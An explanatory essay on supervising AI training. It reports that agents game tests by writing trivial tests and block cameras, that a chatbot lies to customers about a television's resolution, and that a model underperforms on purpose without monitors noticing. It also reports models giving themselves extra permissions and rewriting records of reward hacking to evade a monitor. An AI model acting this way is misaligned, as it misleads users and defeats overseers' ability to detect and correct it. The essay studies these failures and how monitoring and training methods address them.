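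The ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but their programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. In one case, the task was to sort a list of numbers, and the MONA agent's program did so. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged.

The ordinary agent and the MONA agent began to differ before the reward curves showed any clear hacking. When the task was to capitalise the first and last letter of each word in a text, the ordinary agent tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also included whole sentences.

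The ordinary agent also received a score for its tests, so scoring steps did not prevent the hacking. The hacking depended on whether the reward for the program also counted towards the tests. A developer who supervises process therefore has to decide both what to score and how many earlier steps each reward should count towards.

The penalty for length probably made the effect larger, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty was 0.002 per character, so cutting a hundred characters was worth as much as passing two more of the ten tests. This made tests that a one-line program could pass especially attractive. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved these problems too well for training to improve it.

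The camera experiment uses a grid of sixteen squares. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn the reward only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An attempt lasts at most 50 moves, so the move penalties total at most 0.5, and an agent that plans far enough ahead always gains by getting the extra box in.

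When approval was accurate, an agent trained on one move at a time pushed in a single box, as intended. It blocked the camera more often as Farquhar and colleagues let more later moves count. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed to take more moves into account to do the task well, but some settings still produced good work without cheating. With MONA, even an agent that cheated every time at the start of training learned to stop.

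For a version with a neural network, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using data released by Farquhar and colleagues, that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

Heath then replaced the accurate approval with a learned prediction of whether a move would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. His best version never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to insufficient training. The version trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have had time to learn either the task or the cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well learned approval would work with more training.

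In the original camera experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the behaviour of an agent that already did the task perfectly. The simulated overseer's approval therefore favoured the best move in every position, apart from any noise they added. This was a fair test of whether MONA blocks cheating, but it couldn't test what happens when the system has useful knowledge that its overseer lacks.

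In a third setting, approval was computed from the results that followed a step. Reward hacking returned, even though training still gave no direct credit for later rewards.

### A shopping adviser that pleases its customers

Liang and colleagues' chatbot does have private information. It can see eight features of each of three products, while the customer sees at most the prices. She has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and in some cases she also wants the lowest price. After talking to the chatbot, she buys one product or none. Liang and colleagues measure how well this turns out for her as follows:

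- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

In one dialogue, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Television B cost $1,010, and the chatbot had no information about its resolution. Buying C would give the customer a utility of 1, and buying A would give her 0.77. Buying B would give her −1 if it did not have 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that B had 8K resolution, and she bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

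Llama 3.1, a large language model from Meta, simulated the customers in training, their judgments of the chatbots and what happened after each purchase. The chatbots were smaller Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons in which a simulated customer consulted two stores and said which had given better service. The customer decided right after the conversations under immediate feedback, but under partial hindsight first learned whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement.

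The table gives the averages for one of the chatbots on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback during training | Customer's rating | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with results simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but very bad purchases. Only an unsuitable purchase gives negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Ratings rose and utility fell as training went on. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different training method and in two other tasks, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses.

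They then recruited 200 people to use two of the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Each person dealt with one chatbot, which gave prepared answers to questions about the products:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
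| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked only for ratings after the conversation would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good. The purchases were imaginary and the scenarios few, but these results make it less likely that the main experiment's findings came only from using simulated customers. In another check, the simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

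Liang and colleagues argue that an immediate rating depends on the customer's forecast of how her purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that forecast more optimistic by misleading her. But lying about a television's resolution doesn't change its resolution in a simulation, provided that the simulator doesn't read the conversation. Even if the simulator is inaccurate, the chatbot has no reason to lie about the product, which may be why using the chatbot's own smaller model as the simulator worked nearly as well. The chatbot could still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator wrongly assumed that expensive televisions last longer, customers might pay more for televisions that don't last any longer.

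They also prove a result about how much hindsight an evaluator needs. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight that each period's reward has relative to the one before. If she sees N periods of results, what she misses can change her comparison of two options by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a period. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 9 times the range of rewards if N = 0, but only about 0.05 times the range if N = 50. The calculation takes for granted that the results she sees are accurate. It tells a developer how far ahead to simulate, not how good the simulator has to be.

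An evaluator with hindsight also needs to know about the options she didn't take, as one failure shows. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model did. She bought it, and because it met her requirement, she would have had no reason to complain. Her utility was 0.81, and she could not have learned about the missing 0.19 from her own purchase alone. Liang and colleagues also gave evaluators full information about the products, which brought ratings and utility closer together, but real customers rarely have that information.

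### Why the two teams disagree

Each method removes a reward for bad behaviour that the other may leave in place:

| Behaviour | Approval based on a prediction (MONA) | Rating after a simulated result (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving advice that sounds good but turns out badly | Rewarded if the overseer believes it | Penalised if the result exposes it |
| Writing easy tests so that a poor program passes later | No credit for the later pass | Rewarded if the evaluator sees only that the program passed |
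| Taking a good step whose value the overseer can't foresee | Not rewarded | Rewarded if the simulator predicts its value |
| Hiding a cheaper product | Rewarded if the overseer doesn't know about it | Rewarded if the evaluator never finds out |

In Prat's terms, a customer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends sees the action but not its consequence. If the customer waits to see the consequence, the expert again has reason to fear failure, which keeps the expert honest. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately give up that protection to keep out plans the overseer can't follow, and they accept the conformity that results. They write that AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol "would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", their training method.

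Farquhar and colleagues don't think the Go example settles the matter, because the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins more games is a good move. When the measure of success has flaws, a strange strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit one of the flaws, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. They would rather give up the brilliant strategies than risk training a system to exploit the flaws.

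They also reply directly to Liang and colleagues, arguing that advice that flatters or misleads a customer is a single-step hack. They would deal with it by helping the overseer judge the advice better rather than by showing her results. This seems practical for the television, since an overseer who could read the chatbot's product information would see at once that the chatbot had no basis for saying B had 8K resolution. It is less practical when the system's information would take weeks to read or when the overseer couldn't interpret it.

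Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves a step only if it would help her complete the task herself. In a less restrictive version, which they expect will often be the right choice, she predicts how useful the step will be if the system continues. She could also ask a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. The next methods have someone finish the task in a simulator, and the ones after that have the AI system finish it there. In the least safe, the overseer observes the real result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

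Liang and colleagues' method, in which a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice, is similar to the method in which a person finishes the task in a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues worry that a system could nudge that person into unknowingly completing a reward hack. Suppose the shopping chatbot also wrote the product description that the simulator used to decide whether the customer was satisfied. The chatbot could recommend a poor television and describe it generously, and the simulator would then count the customer as satisfied.

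Neither team tested a system that could both mislead a person and tamper with the evidence used to score it. Liang and colleagues' chatbot could mislead its customer but could not tamper with the simulator. The agent in the camera experiment could tamper with the camera but had nobody to persuade, because a formula supplied its approval. A fairer comparison would give one system both opportunities and train it with each method. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to choose according to the task. Hindsight is more attractive for a system that gives advice whose results it can't disguise, and predicted approval for one that can shape the evidence that will later decide its score.

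A simulated result is still a prediction, although the customer doesn't make it. This matters little for a television, since the simulator can look up the resolution. For the thirty-year forecasts that Ought discussed, simulation would replace the overseer's guess with a model's. Simulated hindsight then helps only if the simulator has more information than the overseer or is harder to mislead.

### What MONA might cost

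The most serious practical objection to MONA, and to process-based supervision generally, is that it may sacrifice too much capability. Suppose a coding assistant has spent a week studying a bank's payment software and proposes asking another team how its program rounds fractions of a penny. The answer might explain a fault that nobody else has been able to find. But the overseer hasn't studied the software as closely, so many other questions look just as sensible to her.

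The assistant gains only from proposing a step she likes, not from fixing the fault, so she must be able to rank this question above the others rather than just agree that it is reasonable. Ranking them might require her to repeat much of the assistant's work. Steps meant to find something out are especially hard to rank, because their value depends on what information the assistant already has and what it still lacks.

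The objection may overstate the loss in this example. If the overseer gives all hundred questions the same score, training barely changes which one the assistant asks, and a capable language model may already be inclined to ask the right one. MONA would then fail to improve the assistant but wouldn't make it worse. It would do harm if the overseer scored the right question lower than the rest because it seemed trivial.

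Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well MONA can perform. If the approval for a step equals the value of continuing perfectly afterwards, MONA produces a system that earns as much reward as possible. If the approval equals the value of having a particular expert finish the task, the system does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because an expert may recognise a good move that she wouldn't have thought of. But both results assume that the overseer's predictions are accurate, and the objection is that they may not be.

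She can improve her predictions by letting the assistant explain each step before she scores it, although this gives it more opportunity to persuade her of something false. Because she can score the steps offline, she can also spend far longer on them than she could while the assistant was working. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that she could even commission a research project. Another option is to also count the immediate rewards from the next few steps. As in the camera experiment, this tends to make the system more capable but leaves more room for multi-step hacking.

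The experiments don't show how large the loss would be. The coding problems were simple enough for the model to judge whether a test was correct, and the camera experiment used nearly ideal approval.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised improving monitoring first, since developers could probably still detect reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. They would use MONA when results are an unreliable measure of success and developers also don't trust themselves to judge the quality or safety of a system's steps. It might be worth using earlier to protect an important safety property if even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Developers should then make each step small enough that they can evaluate it accurately and it can't do serious harm on its own. For much more capable systems, they think MONA may become necessary,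 but not sufficient.

Some recent methods for training AI agents on long tasks take the opposite approach and use observed results to judge individual actions:

- After an attempt ends, *RELACE* (2026) shows the model the final outcome and measures how this changes the probability the model gives to each action it took. The change helps to estimate how much credit the action deserves.
- In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a "teacher" sees what happened after an action, and training moves the agent's choices toward the teacher's.
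- *HINT-SD* (2026) applies hindsight feedback only to the turns that contributed to a failure. Correcting just the first of these turns was enough for substantial gains over the methods it was compared with.

MONA's rule would exclude all of these. They could help the assistant in the bank, since an answer that exposed the fault would show that its question was good. But if the assistant had instead made the bank's tests easier and the software then passed, the same kind of feedback could credit it for that.

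## What AI developers report about grading a model's reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic both read their models' reasoning but try to keep it out of the training reward, though each has accidentally included it. This means trying not to lower a coding assistant's score for writing in its chain of thought that it will make a bank's tests easier, even though that is the obvious response.

### Why keep the reasoning out of the reward?

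*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several rival developers, explains why the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is worth protecting. When training rewards only results, a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look harmless, so the reasoning may contain plans that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

Models sometimes write their plans down because they have to. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. For longer reasoning, it must write down intermediate results and read them back, as most people do in long division. At other times a model reasons in writing only because it tends to, and written reasoning is then easier to lose.

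Baker and colleagues, whose 2025 work Korbak and colleagues cite, found that penalising suspicious reasoning can make it less visible without removing the misbehaviour.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, recommends in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers, other things being equal, avoid training a chain of thought to "look nice" and train it only to produce better outputs and actions. It also declines to recommend that developers publish the reasoning, because publishing would put them under pressure to tidy it up for the public.

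The Forum makes an exception for process-based supervision, which may require training the chain of thought. Its brief says this could be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less revealing. Korbak and colleagues likewise think a large improvement in behaviour might be worth a small loss in what the reasoning reveals. Scoring a model on correct arithmetic is presumably less likely to teach it to hide its intentions than scoring it on innocent-sounding thoughts. Still, a developer who follows Ought's advice to supervise reasoning directly can't avoid influencing that reasoning to some extent.

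### What reading the reasoning adds

The rule is worth its cost only if the reasoning tells developers something they couldn't learn from actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the two. It defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, of three kinds:

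- The experimenters change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor must work out why the model's behaviour changed.
- The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took.
- The experimenters can measure some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated, and the monitor must predict it.

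In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. More thinking time also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that during the training of a leading reasoning model, a monitor that read the model's reasoning was much better at spotting reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only what the model did.

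One exception in the later comparison was a test of whether the reasoning reveals sycophancy, on which monitorability was very low. Sycophancy, in which a model tries too hard to please or agree with a user, resembles the behaviour of Prendergast's yes-men. Developers may therefore find conformism harder to detect than other kinds of misbehaviour when they read a model's reasoning.

OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". Monitors got more information when they could read the reasoning behind a reply than when they saw only the reply. The models' answers were apparently less frank than their private reasoning. One would expect this if training had rewarded answers for looking good and had not graded the reasoning.

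Reading a model's reasoning is less useful if the monitor can't judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a jury of three language models assessed another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It classified 42% of the analyses correctly, whereas calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across the three models whose work it assessed, it identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. A human expert given the same material agreed with the original human labels much more closely than the jury did.

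In a second study, Li and colleagues' monitor could detect whether a misleading hint had changed a model's answer, but so could a simple rule based only on the answer. A monitor's success is therefore weak evidence of the reasoning's value unless researchers also test a monitor without access to the reasoning, as OpenAI did.

### A less readable model

OpenAI reported in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at its current scale did not seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor, though it had examined only two training runs. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reported lower monitorability than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI wrote that preserving monitorability remained a core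 research goal.

The fuller account, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), calls the decrease "substantial". When testers instructed Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Access to the reasoning is especially important here, since a deliberate failure and an honest one can look identical from outside. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide a long chain of necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning.

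Astra's control over its reasoning grew especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that grading had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. If that is right, a developer can follow the rule against grading reasoning and still lose monitorability. The change was correlated with Astra's growing ability to work without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of tasks Astra could complete this way might have increased about tenfold. As models need a chain of thought for fewer tasks, developers have to rely more on models' tendency to write one even when they don't need it, and that tendency isn't guaranteed.

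Fortune (2026) also reported concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can reason more before writing each word. OpenAI was quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. In January, the Frontier Model Forum had advised developers to prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning.

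Astra's lower monitorability also complicates the evidence that it behaves better than Sol. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor may have flagged Astra less often partly because it missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was significantly harder to monitor at most output lengths, even when the monitor saw both reasoning and actions. For example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often.

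A gap that large seems unlikely for serious cases, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring systems, because these are visible in the model's actions. Minor flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, including flags for deception and concealed uncertainty. For these, it is harder to tell whether behaviour improved or detection weakened.

### When the reward saw the reasoning

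The clearest breach of the rule came from an error in Anthropic's software. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that the code that calculates rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some of them, a model trained to predict people's preferences received the reasoning. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

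Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in attempts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. But Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the error.

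In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was not relying on a private code in the exact wording. The test doesn't show whether the model leaves things out of its written reasoning. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and claims only that a model gets little help from its chain of thought on matters it doesn't mention there.

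Outside critics were more concerned about how the error had survived. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that an unrelated error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in under 0.01% of episodes, near the end of training. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 is

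1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood estimates that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

Redwood also credits Anthropic for disclosing the error and notes that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the critics, doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects that training on outputs has also affected the reasoning, because the models don't distinguish sharply between the two.

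The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to search for such errors and found some in its own training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that a grader that could see the chain of thought had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood's reviewer wrote that this removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused him.

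His remaining concern was thoughts too rare for such measurements to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader penalized it each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning it, while its other reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. The penalty would apply to 15 attempts in every million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Redwood argues that OpenAI trains its models so extensively that even a tiny share of that training could exceed the training in most published experiments. The corrected figure weakens this argument, but how much depends on the scale of OpenAI's training, which is confidential.

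### A promise that only the reward must keep

A developer who promises to keep a model's reasoning out of the reward may, like Prat's principal, be tempted to break that promise. The promise covers only the reward, so the developer can still read the reasoning. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's full reasoning whenever it uses tools, including in training, and can alert staff who have the power to stop the work.

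Breaking the promise also does harm differently in AI training than in fund management. A fund manager chooses his trades based on what he expects his investor to see, so one secret look would not change what he had already bought. Training changes a model according to what the reward actually depended on, whether or not anybody intended it. Anthropic's error could therefore have changed its models even though the company meant to keep the rule and the models may not have known that the reward code had access to their reasoning.

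Astra's reasoning may already depend somewhat on who is watching. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could lead it to write a disproportionately shorter one. OpenAI also found that Astra reasoned slightly more often about how it would be graded or monitored as training went on. These findings suggest that observation can affect what a model writes without any change in the reward, though they don't show that Astra cares what developers think of it.

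### Who can check?

In Prat's model, the principal's promise works only if the agent believes it. The people who most need assurance that developers follow their rule are outsiders who rely on monitoring as evidence that a model is safe, and they usually see little of the reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that a developer's summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction that a monitor would need to see. Outsiders couldn't tell from even the complete reasoning whether the reward had depended on it.

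Redwood proposes a more direct test, in which an auditor takes a recorded attempt, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the reward code again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning. The auditor would need access to the training software and a representative sample of tasks, but wouldn't have to interpret why the model acted as it did.

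Without such access, outsiders depend on what the company tells them. OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to a reviewer at Redwood and added answers to his most important questions. He mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions, but wrote that the evidence would not convince someone who assumed the company was reporting selectively. Anthropic shared the redacted parts of its report with an internal team that tests the company's claims, and it planned to share them with some external reviewers. Both arrangements are better than a bare assurance, but the company still decides what to share and with whom.

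Publishing monitorability scores, as the Forum recommends, would let outsiders notice when a model becomes harder to read, but not learn why. Astra's scores fell even though OpenAI believes it kept the rule. Redwood also describes a hypothetical case in which the rule was broken and the score stayed constant.

### Choosing between models by what monitors find

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers who use monitors to find and fix flaws in training tasks may put "evolutionary pressure" on models' reasoning over several training runs.

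Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to her training method after a monitor reports cheating. Ten of them stop the cheating, five only hide it from the monitor, and the rest do nothing. If she adopts one that makes the alerts disappear, the chance that it only hid the cheating is 5/15, or one in three. If a separate check of the model's actions catches four of the five that hide it, the chance falls to 1/11, or about 9%. She could also avoid trying changes that are likely to hide cheating, for example by repairing a test that accepts bad programs instead of penalising talk of cheating.

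Anthropic tries to limit the pressure in a similar way, by not training directly against its monitors or repeatedly adjusting a fix until their alerts stop. When a monitor reveals a problem, researchers look for the cause, reproduce it in a small separate evaluation, and develop a fix using training data from a third source. After staff saw an early version of Mythos Preview give itself extra permissions and take destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model could not gain by taking the same shortcuts more discreetly.

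Anthropic's tests of its training monitor suggest why the separation matters. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacking so that the monitor would be less likely to notice the hacking. With one attempt, none of the hacks fell below the level that triggers a severe alert. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train its models against the monitor. But a developer who kept revising her training method until the alerts stopped would give the model the same kind of feedback, only much more slowly.

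Korbak and colleagues also suggest that developers could return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. This would select for readable reasoning, which is better than selecting for reassuring reasoning. But a monitorability score covers only the kinds of behaviour that its evaluations test, and a model could be open about all of those while leaving out something the evaluations don't test.
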